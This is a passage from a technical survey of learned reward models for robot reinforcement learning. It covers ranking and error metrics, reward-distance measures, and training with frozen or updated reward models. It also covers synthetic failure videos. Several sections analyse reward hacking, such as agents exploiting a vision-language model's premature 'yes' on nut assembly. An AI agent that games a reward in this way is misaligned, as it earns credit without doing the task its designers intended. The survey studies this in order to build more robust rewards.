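*Kendall's tau* measures how well the model ranks attempts by quality. Four videos, ordered from best to worst, might show a clean delivery, a delivery that topples the bowl, a cup carried halfway, and a cup never lifted. They form six pairs. Tau is the number of pairs the model puts in the right order minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. If the model gets one pair wrong, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. In the version Liang and colleagues use, a tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the total. The elapsed-time control gives every finished video the same final score, so its tau is 0.

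Even with a tau of 0.67, the pair ranked wrongly could be the one that matters. Swapping the two deliveries lowers tau as much as swapping the two failures, but only the first mistake would lead a robot to learn that the bowl doesn't matter. Liang and colleagues also compare only final scores with how much of the task was fulfilled at the end, so a hard bump that leaves no trace doesn't affect the result.

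Human comparisons can cover such things. Tian and colleagues add up a model's rewards over each rollout and count how often the larger total belongs to the rollout that a person rated higher:

A = (pairs ordered as the person ordered them) / (all pairs the person rated differently).

Guessing gives an A of 0.5. Without ties, A equals (tau + 1)/2, so a tau of 0.67 corresponds to an A of 0.83. In a test on real robots, agreement fell from 0.72–0.77 for picking and placing to 0.52–0.62 for using tools. Adding up rewards that are never negative favours longer rollouts, as it does with the classifier output D.

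When videos are labelled only as successes or failures, researchers can pair each success with a failure and count how often the reward model gives the success a higher final score. GPT-6.1 Sol did this for 90% of the pairs in *RoboValue*, and RoboReward-4B did it for 28%. Random guessing would give about 50%, but this measure counts ties as errors, and RoboReward-4B produces many ties because it has only five possible grades.

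Another measure is the gap between the average final scores of successes and failures. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests how well scores separate successful from suboptimal attempts, in addition to measuring rank correlation. The gap depends on the scale, since doubling every score doubles it, and an average can hide the worst error. If all successes score 0.9, nine failures score 0.3 and a tenth scores 1.0, the gap is 0.53 even though the highest-scoring behaviour is a failure. Converting scores into predictions of success or failure makes the result depend on a threshold. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* counts a final value above 0.9 as a predicted success, so a model whose successes all end at 0.85 would miss every one of them, even if it ranked every video correctly.

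### Errors on a five-point scale

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, grade the final state of each attempt from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, a 3 means good progress with major requirements violated, and a 5 means that every requirement is met. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between the predicted grade r̂ and the correct grade r over N videos:

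MAE = (1/N) · Σ |r̂ᵢ − rᵢ|.

Mean absolute error (MAE) measures how far predicted grades are from the correct ones, which a ranking does not. If grades 1 to 5 were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an MAE of 1.2. By comparison, RoboReward's 8B model had an MAE of 0.67 on RoboReward's own benchmark.

MAE counts overestimates and underestimates equally. Over eight videos, a model that grades four of them one grade too low has an MAE of 0.5, and so does a model that grades seven correctly but gives a complete failure a 5. The first model may still be a usable reward, but the agent can exploit the second model's error.

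### Setbacks and recoveries

For a reward that scores every moment, what matters most is whether the score falls when the robot undoes its own work. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, in which people had marked when each condition of the task was met or lost. About nine in ten changes in task state were improvements, so a model that always predicts a rise is usually right. The informative number is therefore the *F1 score for falls*, which combines precision (the share of predicted falls that were real) with recall (the share of real falls that the model caught):

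F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

| Model | VOC (Pearson) | Kendall's tau | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

None of the models reliably tracked drops in progress. RoboReward detected only 4% of them, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes. VLAC-Cut, whose training data include failures and recoveries, tracked drops best among the specialised single-camera models, but it ranked finished attempts less well than RoboReward. In one video, the robot knocks over a bookshelf and true progress drops to zero. Five of the nine models plotted for that video lowered their scores, but VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than it was before the bookshelf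 fell.

Results also depend on how people query the model. Given the whole video, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 24% of falls, and 74% of the falls it reported were real. Given two images at a time, it detected 36%, but only a third of the falls it reported were real. A benchmark result therefore measures the combination of model, prompt and camera views.

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark focused on mistakes. It contains 3,156 recorded episodes, about 15.7 hours in total, of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The model's target value rises through each stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again. The benchmark measures the absolute error between the model's predictions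 and this target. It also computes the rank correlation between predictions and target values, instead of between predictions and time, so correctly predicting a setback raises the correlation.

During an error, a rule lowers the target as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. If progress stood at 60% and had been rising by one point per frame, an error lasting 20 frames lowers it to 40%. A dropped bottle that the robot retrieves quickly therefore lowers the target less than a harmless fumble that takes longer.

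Their own model, REMORA, had a lower error than the earlier SARM on the bottle task (0.033 against 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1), but SARM had the better rank correlation (0.978 against 0.959). Neither figure is a good measure of how the models score mistakes, because error frames make up only about 3% of the labelled frames in the bottle data. In the parcel test set, only one episode in 196 contains a mistake. Every episode also ends in success, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would withhold reward from a robot that never repairs the damage.

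*RoboValue* includes videos in which the robot makes the same initial error and then ignores it, fixes it, or tries to fix it and fails. To get credit for a failed repair, a model's score has to fall at the error, rise during the attempt and fall again when the attempt fails. The best model met all the requirements for the given outcome in only 39% of cases. Liu and colleagues also check the timing by comparing the start of the largest drop in the score with the start of the error. In one video, RoboFAC, a model trained on robot failures, lowered its score near the error, but its largest drop came earlier, during normal work, so the measured onset was off by 45% of the video's length.

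### Who decides the right answer?

Tian and colleagues complain that the labels in reward benchmarks are often sparse and often come from heuristics or vision-language models instead of people. Zhang and colleagues point out that labels from a model inherit that model's errors. If the annotating model fails to detect toppled bowls, a reward model that also misses them will look accurate.

Human involvement varies a good deal between benchmarks. Many of the test videos in RoboReward's benchmark show successes to which language models have attached a new instruction and a grade. A person then checked every example, and the researchers discarded those that did not pass. This removes bad labels, but confirming a proposed grade is easier than choosing one, and the discarded examples may include the borderline cases on which reward models differ most. The benchmark also contains robot trials for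 which people chose the grades. Liu and colleagues annotated their test videos by hand, but used a language model to judge how well other models describe the current step.

Scoring a model against a correct human label can still penalise it for missing a decisive moment that the camera hid. Liang and colleagues labelled what each view shows and found that about a third of the views gave only partial evidence. None of the models they tested had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient.

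### Comparing two reward functions directly

In a simulator, researchers often know the true reward and can compare the learned one with it. They can't just subtract one from the other, because rewards with different values may lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. A robot that gains this bonus by moving the cup towards the shelf loses it by moving the cup away again.

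*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the *EPIC distance*, which ignores such differences. It converts both rewards to a standard form without shaping, computes their Pearson correlation ρ over a chosen set of transitions, and takes

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are equivalent, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are opposites. "Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions", which introduced the distance, proves that it limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward. In the paper's experiments, the distance also predicted how well the resulting policies did, even in environments that the reward had not been trained on.

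The distance depends heavily on the choice of transitions. R₁ gives 1 for a cup on the shelf, and R₂ also subtracts 5 for a fallen bowl. We treat each finished attempt as a single step and assume that half the attempts deliver the cup, whether or not the bowl falls. If the bowl falls in half of the attempts, the distance between R₁ and R₂ is 0.63. If it falls in one attempt in a thousand, the distance is only 0.15, although R₁ does not penalise a fallen bowl in either case.

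*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's standard form requires evaluating a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The calculation can include impossible transitions, such as a cup that is on the table in one frame and on the shelf in the next. The paper proposes a distance that uses the environment's dynamics to compare rewards on plausible transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain only a few of the possible transitions. None of these distances can measure the quality of a reward learned from kitchen videos unless the true reward is available.

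Simpler checks are also possible when the true reward is known. *LEMUR* correlates learned and true rewards state by state, but warns that this correlation can be high even when the model ranks whole behaviours wrongly. This could happen if the learned reward is right in every frame except the one in which the bowl breaks.

### Does offline accuracy predict training results?

Lee and colleagues tested this in Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict rewards from videos of whole episodes, saved versions of it at different stages of training, and measured each version's MAE on held-out episodes. They then used each version as the reward for improving a pretrained robot policy on three tasks. More accurate rewards led to higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.83.

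Policies learned much more slowly from a learned success-or-failure reward than from a learned progress score, whether that score was continuous or had five levels. A likely reason is that a mistake near the boundary of success makes a binary reward completely wrong, whereas a progress score may be off by only one level. Sparse feedback alone can't explain the difference, because the simulator's own success-or-failure signal worked slightly better than the learned progress scores.

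The correlation of 0.83 is encouraging, but it comes from versions of one model, including an untrained one, on three tasks in one simulator. A strong correlation is easier to get across such a wide range of accuracy, and it is weaker evidence that the benchmark can rank two good models with similar errors. On a real robot, Lee and colleagues compared two reward models, and the one with the lower benchmark error produced better policies on both tasks. With only two models, however, the rankings would agree half the time by chance.

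The relationship may also weaken as training continues, because an offline test weights each video by how often it occurs in the test set, and an agent changes those frequencies as it learns. Suppose a model grades 999 of 1,000 test videos correctly but gives a 5 to one complete failure, for an MAE of 0.004. If the agent discovers that failure and repeats it in half of its attempts, the MAE on the agent's own behaviour is at least 2. In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues note that deployed reward models often have to score failures unlike their training data, including those that arise when an agent explores.

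The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on how people use its scores. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts requires only a roughly correct ranking, and the survey's strongest models can provide one. The top tenth of attempts, ranked by these models' final scores, contained about twice the usual share of complete successes. Reinforcement learning requires more accuracy because the policy learns to exploit the model's errors. Success after training doesn't establish whether the model is accurate either, as the agent's trick in Q\*bert showed. Zhang and colleagues add that success also depends on exploration, the policy's architecture and how the environment is reset.

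## What happens when an agent is trained on the learned reward?

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores rollouts that the agent produces. Do's and Don'ts (DoDont) is the simplest case to follow, because Kim and colleagues train a classifier on a few clips, freeze its weights, and use it to guide a simulated agent.

### Guiding an agent that has no task

In *unsupervised skill discovery*, one policy learns many different behaviours, or skills, without any reward from people. At the start of each episode the policy receives a random vector z, and training teaches it to behave differently for different values of z. Kim and colleagues build on an existing method called METRA, which learns a function φ that turns each state into a point in an abstract space. For a step from state s to state s′, METRA's reward is

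(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz,

which measures how far the step moves the agent in the direction of z. Consecutive states can be at most one unit apart in this space, so the agent earns most by reaching states that are many steps away.

Nothing in this reward favours running over rolling. METRA's simulated four-legged robot mostly learned to roll across the ground, which could damage a real machine. Kim and colleagues add a person's preferences in three steps:

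1. They collect four videos of desired behaviour and four of undesired behaviour, without actions or rewards.
2. They train a small network to tell whether two consecutive frames come from a desired or an undesired video. Its output, p̂(s, s′), is close to 1 for desired transitions and close to 0 for undesired ones.
3. They freeze the network and multiply METRA's reward by its output.

Apart from a constant factor, the combined reward is

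r(s, s′, z) = p̂(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz.

Suppose a step moves the agent 0.8 units in the direction of z. If the classifier classifies the movement as running and outputs 0.95, the reward is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the movement looks like rolling and the output is 0.05, the reward is 0.04. An agent that stands still gets no reward, even if its posture scores highly. If the reward were just the classifier's output or its log-odds, the agent could get reward by holding a pose that scores highly.

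Multiplying by p̂ can also reward an agent for ending where it started. Kim and colleagues first tried using p̂ as the maximum distance between φ(s) and φ(s′), leaving METRA's reward unchanged. This had little effect until φ had adapted to the new limit, and the agent's running got worse early in training. They then derived the product by dividing φ by p̂. But p̂ depends on two states, so the rescaled φ no longer assigns one fixed point to each state, and the two versions are not quite equivalent. In the original version, a round trip earns nothing in total. With the product, an agent that runs ten units forward at a weight of 0.95 and rolls ten units back at 0.05 earns 9.5 − 0.5 = 9. On an open plain it would earn more by continuing to run forward, so this should matter mainly where space is limited.

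### What the eight videos achieved

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Cheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), Quadruped (a four-legged robot) and Kitchen, in which a robot arm can do six tasks such as opening a microwave. They compared it with METRA alone and with a version of METRA that multiplied the reward by a handwritten score instead of the classifier's output.

| Desired videos | Undesired videos | DoDont | METRA alone | METRA with a handwritten score |
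|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Random movement | Runs upright, in many directions | Quadruped mostly rolls | Works for Cheetah, struggles with Quadruped |
| Moving right | Moving left | Covers the right side, avoids the left | Covers both sides | Very effective, since the rule is easy to write |
| Running | Rolling or flipping | Runs without rolling or flipping | Does not avoid these movements | Falls short on Cheetah |
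| Recorded kitchen tasks | Random movement | Completes more tasks than METRA | Completes fewer tasks | Does not learn the tasks effectively |

The handwritten score failed on Cheetah because running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping. Two other baselines, SMERL and DGPO, add a reward for diverse behaviour to the classifier's output. In the running experiments, they learned little more than standing upright near the starting point. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the diversity measure, which an agent can satisfy by holding different static poses. Adding the two rewards may also contribute, since the agent then earns reward for an approved pose even if it stays put. When they added p̂ to METRA's reward instead of multiplying the two, none of the versions they tried did as well, though they note that careful tuning might close the gap.

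The paper shows these results as graphs and gives exact scores only for an offline version that adds the classifier to a method called HILP. Across 16 tasks and two datasets, the scores average 516 with the classifier and 470 without it, on a scale that goes up to about 1,000. The classifier helped in 26 of the 32 cases and made no difference in one. Its effect varied, and for quadruped walking it raised the score from 542 to 753 on one dataset but lowered it from 605 to 568 on the other. The desired videos showed the tasks that were later tested, which gave the version with the classifier information that HILP alone did not have.

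One desired and one undesired video were enough for Quadruped to learn to run, including in directions that the desired video did not show. Kim and colleagues then weakened the penalty for undesired behaviour by raising every classifier output below 0.5 to 0.5, so that undesired movements kept half their reward. With the weaker penalty, the agent initially got worse and took much longer to learn. This doesn't test training without undesired videos, because the classifier had still learned from both kinds.

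Producing the videos also took more human effort than their small number suggests. The desired videos of running came from agents that had trained for more than two million steps on the simulator's true reward. The experiment shows that a few clips can convey what "running" means, but someone had already written a reward for running to make those clips.

The researchers also had to stop the classifier from using the floor's colour, rather than the agent's body, to tell the videos apart. In the running and rolling experiments, they therefore showed it videos with a plain floor. METRA needs a coloured floor to work out its location from images, so they gave the policy the simulator's state variables instead. Spotting this problem required knowing which feature the classifier might rely on.

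The main limitation, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge, is that all the videos came from the agent's own domain, so the classifier judged the same simulated body it had seen in training. They suggest using general real-world videos but did not test this.

### The right pose with the block in the wrong place

Biza, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *On-Robot Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Contrastive Rewards*, train real robots with a reward learned partly from videos. Their network compares the current image s with a goal image g, taken from the end of a successful video, and outputs a similarity S(s; g) between −1 and 1. They rescale it to

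Φ(s) = (S(s; g) + 1)/2,

which they call the state's value.

A temporal loss, taken from an earlier method, VIP, trains the network to assign rising values over the course of a successful video. Ideally, Φ equals a discount factor raised to the number of steps left before the goal. With a discount of 0.98, a state 50 steps from the goal would have a value of 0.36, and one ten steps away would have 0.82.

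The researchers give an example of what this loss can miss, in which a robot has to pick up a block. A model trained only with the temporal loss gave a high value to an image where the arm was in the same pose as in the goal image but the block was in the wrong place. In successful videos, the arm reaches its final pose with the block in its gripper, so a network trained on them isn't penalised for measuring progress by the arm alone. The block is also much smaller than the arm. Biza and colleagues suspect that small objects are one reason competing methods ignored the object and overfitted to the robot's movement.

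They therefore add a contrastive loss. With the weights they used, the total is

L = L_VIP − S(g; g′) + S(g; g_neg).

Minimising this objective makes goal images g and g′ from different successes more similar, and makes g less similar to a negative image g_neg. The negatives are the last frames of the agent's recent failures. If the agent raises an empty gripper, images of that mistake soon enter the training data as negatives. The temporal loss then extends the correction to the moments before the mistake.

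The agent's reward for each step is

r = R(s, a, s′) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where R is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The change in value is a form of potential shaping, so a round trip gains nothing from it. When the researchers used Φ(s′) itself as the learned part of the reward, the agent did about as well on easy tasks but much worse on hard ones.

In simulation, all four training runs learned to pick up a cube, lift a block and move a can, but only one of the four learned to stack blocks. With earlier reward-learning methods, or with training on R alone, agents generally learned only the lifting task. The same was true when the model kept training on the agent's new data but used only the temporal loss. Training on new data was therefore not enough unless the model also learned that these attempts were failures.

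The reward was most useful when the agent rarely succeeded by chance. Biza and colleagues also gave agents demonstrations with recorded actions. With 20 demonstrations of moving the can, agents averaged a return of 89.3 with the learned reward and 0 without it. With five demonstrations of picking up the cube, the learned reward made almost no difference (53.4 against 54.6). On a coffee-making task, agents occasionally succeeded but had not learned to do so reliably after 500,000 steps.

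On real robots, a Franka arm learned to lift a soft toy and to open a kettle by pressing a button. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, learned to open a drawer with an arm mounted on its back. Each task took one to two hours, and training on R alone failed. In separate runs, Spot opened the drawer by gripping its handle, top or bottom, or by putting a finger through the handle. This flexibility is useful if all that matters is that the drawer ends up open, but the reward would not enforce a preference for using the handle.

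The learned reward also needed a separate success detector. For the toy and the drawer, the researchers used image-segmentation models and simple rules about the object's position or size. For the kettle, they asked GPT-4o whether it was open. The detector supplied R and determined which episodes counted as failures. For the cup and the shelf, a detector that ignored the bowl would reward a delivery that knocked the bowl over, and images of the fallen bowl would never be used as negative examples.

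### Why a frozen reward invites hacking

The learned reward r̂ is the true reward r plus an error e. Training maximises E[r] + E[e], so an agent can improve its score either by doing the task better or by finding states where the model overestimates the reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when the agent improves its score mainly by exploiting these errors.

A small average error in the reward model gives little protection, because training favours the behaviour that the model overrates most. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the model's errors on different kinds of failure are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Among 100 kinds of failure, the highest-scoring one will get about 0.75 on average, so success still scores higher. Among 10,000, it will get about 1.16, which is more than success is worth. The same reward model can therefore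 become less safe to use when the agent searches more thoroughly.

The learned reward's largest errors are also likely to be on behaviour missing from the training videos, like the thrown cup, where no label constrains the score. An untrained agent soon produces such behaviour because it tries many movements that no demonstrator had a reason to film, such as raising an empty gripper.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a frozen vision-language model to check at each step whether a simulated robot had finished assembling a nut. The model often output "yes" too early, for instance when the robot had only picked the nut up. Over five training runs, the average reward from the model rose steeply, but the agents never completed the task.

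DoDont also used a frozen network and did not show this failure. Its classifier only scales a reward for movement, so an overrated posture gets no reward without movement. Its undesired videos often showed random movement, which is roughly how an untrained agent behaves, so they covered much of what the classifier had to score early in training. An agent that was more capable or trained for longer could still find an exploitable error.

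### False positives do more harm than false negatives

A *false positive* is a failure that the model scores as a success, and a *false negative* is a success that it scores as a failure. Gumbsch and colleagues tried to remove false positives without retraining the vision-language model. They used another model to rewrite the task instruction repeatedly, and tested each version on clips cut from a few demonstrations. Clips that stopped before the task was complete served as failures. They kept the instruction with the highest value of

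(share of failures rejected) + 0.01 · (share of successes accepted).

For a task that involves moving a can, the results were:

| Instruction | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 26.1% |
| Rewritten | 68.8% | 0% |

With the rewritten instruction, accuracy averaged over successes and failures fell from 87% to 84%, but agents trained with that instruction completed the task more often. Choosing a reward by this average, which weights both kinds of error equally, would have meant choosing the worse one.

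If the false positives were random, a rate of 26.1% would be less harmful, because a failure would earn 0.26 on average and a success would earn 1. But Gumbsch and colleagues turned off random sampling, so the model gives the same answer every time it sees the same images. If it always accepts a can that the robot has merely picked up, then picking up the can earns as much as finishing the task and is easier. False negatives are less harmful here, because they deny the agent credit for some successes but don't give it credit for failures.

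The rewritten instructions also described the objects and the conditions for success in more detail, so this test does not isolate the effects of the two kinds of error. The researchers measured the error rates on the same three demonstrations they used to choose the instruction. On some tasks, the original wording was too strict, and rewriting it helped the model recognise successes. False negatives also become serious if they are too common, because an agent learns nothing from a model that always answers no, even though that model has no false positives. The search often got stuck on instructions that made the model always answer no, so the researchers ran it ten times for each task.

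They also compared reward models on four tasks in Meta-World, a simulated benchmark with a robot arm. Even with the true reward, success peaked at 60–80%. Most of the other frozen models failed to produce meaningful success rates, including RoboReward, which has improved policies on real robots in other experiments. Rewriting the instruction raised success by up to 40%. In three runs on a single real-world task, putting a lid on a pot with a Franka arm, the rewritten instruction gave a success rate after about 100 episodes that was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that with the true reward. The researchers warn that an instruction tuned to a few demonstrations could overfit if lighting or camera position later changes.

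### Updating the reward during training

Researchers can correct the reward as the agent finds errors in it, instead of making it safe in advance. Stanford's lecture describes doing this by adding the states the agent visits to the classifier's negative examples. The lecture reports that a robot trained with a learned success classifier and 50 demonstrations succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 26% for direct imitation. It also warns that training the classifier and the policy against each other can be unstable.

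If a competent agent's successes are also used as negative examples, the learned reward for them can fall, even with balanced batches. Biza and colleagues avoid this by taking negatives only from failed episodes, which requires a success detector.

*PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues) uses a gentler correction that needs no detector. Its model estimates what fraction of the way to the goal the agent has come, given a starting image, the current image and a goal image. It learns this from the order of frames in expert videos. The model also estimates its uncertainty, and higher uncertainty lowers the reward. While the agent trains, the researchers repeatedly train the model to lower its estimates for the agent's own rollouts, from the current estimate μ towards a target of 0.9μ. They also keep training it on the expert videos so that it can still recognise real progress.

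A simplified calculation shows how this differs from labelling everything the agent does as a failure. Take an image that should have a score of 0.8 according to the expert videos, and assume that the model minimises squared error:

| How often the image appears in the agent's rollouts | Final score with a target of 0.9μ | Final score with a target of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| As often as in the expert videos | 0.73 | 0.40 |
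| Ten times as often | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Only in the agent's rollouts | falls towards 0 | 0 |

Images that only the agent produces lose their value with either target, although this takes many updates with the gentler one. The main difference is that states experts also reach keep much more of their value with the gentler target, though it still falls if the agent visits them often enough.

Something like this may have happened in a simple reaching task, one of the six Meta-World tasks that Ayalew and colleagues tested. The agent did well after only 10% of the training steps, but its return then declined. The decline was smaller without the correction. The researchers suspect that the correction was penalising behaviour that had become almost as good as the expert's.

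The correction helped on harder tasks, especially opening a door and using a hammer. On the hammer and drawer-opening tasks, PROGRESSOR needed only 10% of the training steps to outperform the competing methods. Without the correction, it still beat all of them on the drawer and reaching tasks, so the original estimate of progress accounts for part of its success. One competing reward, learned only from expert videos and never updated, failed on all six tasks. The researchers also tested PROGRESSOR on a real robot, but they used a frozen model and stored demonstrations, so that experiment did not test the correction.

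### Learning the probability of success

Marking down the agent's behaviour makes sense only while the agent is worse than the experts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, published in September, use the outcomes of the agent's attempts instead. Their model, eVTA₀, learns from both successful and failed rollouts to estimate

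p_t = P(the attempt will succeed | what has happened up to step t).

Estimating the probability of success at each step requires only one label per rollout, success or failure. The estimates for intermediate steps follow from the condition that the probability now must equal the average probability one step later. Suppose that once the gripper has lifted the cup, the arm has a 60% chance of clearing the bowl. If it clears the bowl, 80% of attempts succeed, and if it hits the bowl, only 5% do. The probability of success at the moment of lifting is then 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.5.

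During training, the target for the last frame is the outcome, 1 or 0. The target for each earlier frame is a slowly updated copy of the model's prediction for the next frame, which passes information about the outcome backwards through the rollout. Wu and colleagues also tried labelling every frame with the final outcome, as a simple video classifier does. In theory both approaches lead to the same probabilities, but the outcome labels are noisier. In successful demonstrations, the correlation between score and time was 0.37 with outcome labels and 0.84 with next-frame targets. Outcome labels gave a slightly lower error at the end of the rollout (0.04 against 0.06), so the benefit of next-frame targets is in the earlier steps.

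The agent's reward at each step is p_t − 1. Like the classifier output D, p_t alone would favour longer episodes. Subtracting 1 makes each step a penalty that shrinks as success becomes more likely. However, if an episode can end early in failure, the agent can sometimes get a higher total reward by failing immediately. Ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, give a total reward of −5, whereas an immediate failure gives −1 at worst.

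Wu and colleagues trained the model on 890 successful and 710 failed rollouts from the simulated benchmark LIBERO. They then used it, without further updates, to improve a pretrained robot policy over 6,400 practice episodes. Success rates rose by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on the four groups of tasks. On the longest tasks, the choice of reward made a large difference:

| Reward | Change in success rate on the longest tasks |
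|---|---|
| eVTA₀ | +10.8 points |
| Handwritten | +2.2 points |
| Success or failure only | −1.4 points |
| Robometer | −13.8 points |

Optimising a learned reward can therefore make a working policy considerably worse. However, the training configuration lists only one random seed, and eVTA₀ had learned from failures in the same benchmark.

A success probability also depends on which policy is acting. A loose grip on the cup may lead to success 30% of the time for a weak policy and 90% for a skilled one. As the policy improves, a frozen model's estimates become outdated even if the agent never exploits them. Wu and colleagues therefore update the model with new rollouts between rounds of policy training.

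They tested this on a real Franka arm with two tasks. In one, the robot had to pick up a carrot from a moving conveyor and put it on a plate. In the other, it had to stack one shuttlecock on another. Each round used 50 new rollouts. For comparison, they trained a reward model once on all 100 rollouts and kept it fixed while training the policy.

| Policy | Carrot | Shuttlecock |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32/50 | 30/50 |
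| Fixed reward model | 36/50 | 39/50 |
| Updated reward model, round 1 | 35/50 | 38/50 |
| Updated reward model, round 2 | 42/50 | 43/50 |

The policy trained with the updated reward succeeded more often on both tasks, but only by six and four successes out of 50, which could partly be chance. Training also had two stages in one condition and one in the other, so the gain may not come entirely from the reward model.

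Wu and colleagues give failed rollouts a higher target the more closely they resemble successes, because some fail only by running out of time. This is reasonable when the robot was about to put the cup down, but it could reintroduce false positives. A delivery that knocks over the bowl may also closely resemble a clean one, and its target would then rise too.

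## Where do videos of undesired behaviour come from, and how much do they help?

Wu and colleagues could train eVTA₀ on 710 failed rollouts because a simulator produces failures easily. Researchers have recorded far fewer failures on real robots, so they train many reward models on *synthetic negatives*, which they make by editing or relabelling successful videos. These teach a model which task an instruction refers to and how far an attempt has progressed. It is less clear that they teach it to notice a toppled bowl.

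### Why recorded failures are scarce

A robot has to act out each bad attempt in real time, and then someone has to put the objects back, whereas a language model can write thousands of bad answers in an hour for people to judge directly. Some robot failures also damage the robot or endanger people nearby. Tian and colleagues therefore regard producing the rollouts, more than judging them, as the main burden.

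Many recordings of failures are never released, because laboratories that build datasets for imitation learning discard them. Tian and colleagues add that companies keep most recordings of dangerous moments in autonomous driving private.

Open X-Embodiment, which pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, consists mostly of successes. Two other large collections, DROID and BridgeData, also consist mostly of successes, according to the survey by Liang and colleagues. Newer datasets include more failures. RoboMIND has about 5,000 failures from real robots that people controlled remotely, with notes on the causes. RoboFAC has 9,440, but only 480 of them involve real robots, according to the breakdown in Liang and colleagues' Robometer paper.

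Collecting failure videos from routine testing takes less effort, because policies fail often enough that nobody has to stage a failure. In RoboArena, evaluators at several sites choose a task, run several policies on it without knowing which is which, and score each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues want laboratories and companies to release such recordings instead of discarding them.

### Turning a success into a failure

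Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create failures by playing part of a successful video backwards. Their model R takes an instruction z and the frames so far, o₁ to oₜ, and estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1. In a successful video of T frames, the target at frame t is t/T. If the video shows a different task from the instruction, the target is 0 throughout. The basic loss is

L_progress = Σₜ [R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σₜ [R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z)]²,

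where o′ is a video of another task. To rewind a video, the researchers cut it at a random frame i, throw away the rest, and append the previous k frames in reverse order. This adds a second loss:

L_rewind = Σₜ₌₁…ᵢ [R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T]² + Σₜ₌₁…ₖ [R(o₁…oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁…oᵢ₋ₜ, z) − (i − t)/T]².

With eight frames, a cut at frame 5 and three rewound frames, the targets are 1/8, 2/8, 3/8, 4/8 and 5/8, followed by 4/8, 3/8 and 2/8. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot picking up a cup. If the video reverses just as the gripper closes, the robot appears to try to grasp the cup and then drop it.

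A model that merely counts frames would get the rewound part wrong. To make counting harder, the researchers tell the network the position of only the first frame. When they gave it the position of every frame, its scores rose more steadily through successful videos of new tasks (a rank correlation with time of 0.85, up from 0.79), but it became worse at ranking rollouts. They measured this on 17 simulated tasks that were not in the training set, using failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts:

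| Version | Rank correlation with the correct order |
|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.82 |
| With the position of every frame | 0.71 |
| Without rewinding | 0.56 |

The rollouts came from policies in training, so rewinding helped the model judge failures that nobody had made by editing.

Policies trained with ReWiND's reward also did well, succeeding 79% of the time on eight new simulated tasks, about twice as often as with the next best method, VLC. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with VLC's reward raised it from 8% to 10%. A person watched the real robot and, when it succeeded, gave a bonus and ended the episode, so ReWiND's reward had to guide the robot towards success but did not have to detect it. In simulation, policies trained with only the success bonus almost never succeeded.

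Zhang and colleagues accept that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that this should do no harm because the model will never have to score such scenes in use. It seems more serious that rewinding cannot show accidents missing from the original video. If a bowl stays upright throughout a delivery, it also stays upright when the video runs backwards. *SPUR* keeps the rewinding but adds a loss based on preferences over rewound and mismatched videos, so it doesn't need to assign an exact progress value to every failure. This changes how the videos are labelled but does not add new kinds of accident to the training data.

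A second method is to make an example of failure by cutting a video of a success short and keeping its instruction. If a video of a cup being put on a shelf stops halfway, the cup is still in the air, so the model learns that carrying a cup towards a shelf is not the same as putting it there. In the nut-assembly experiment, a frozen model often answered "yes" when the robot had only picked up the nut, and shortened videos target that error.

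The third method keeps the same video but changes the instruction. Lee and colleagues give the example of a robot that puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. The same video would show partial progress if the instruction were to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot handled the pepper, and no progress if the instruction were to clean the pot.

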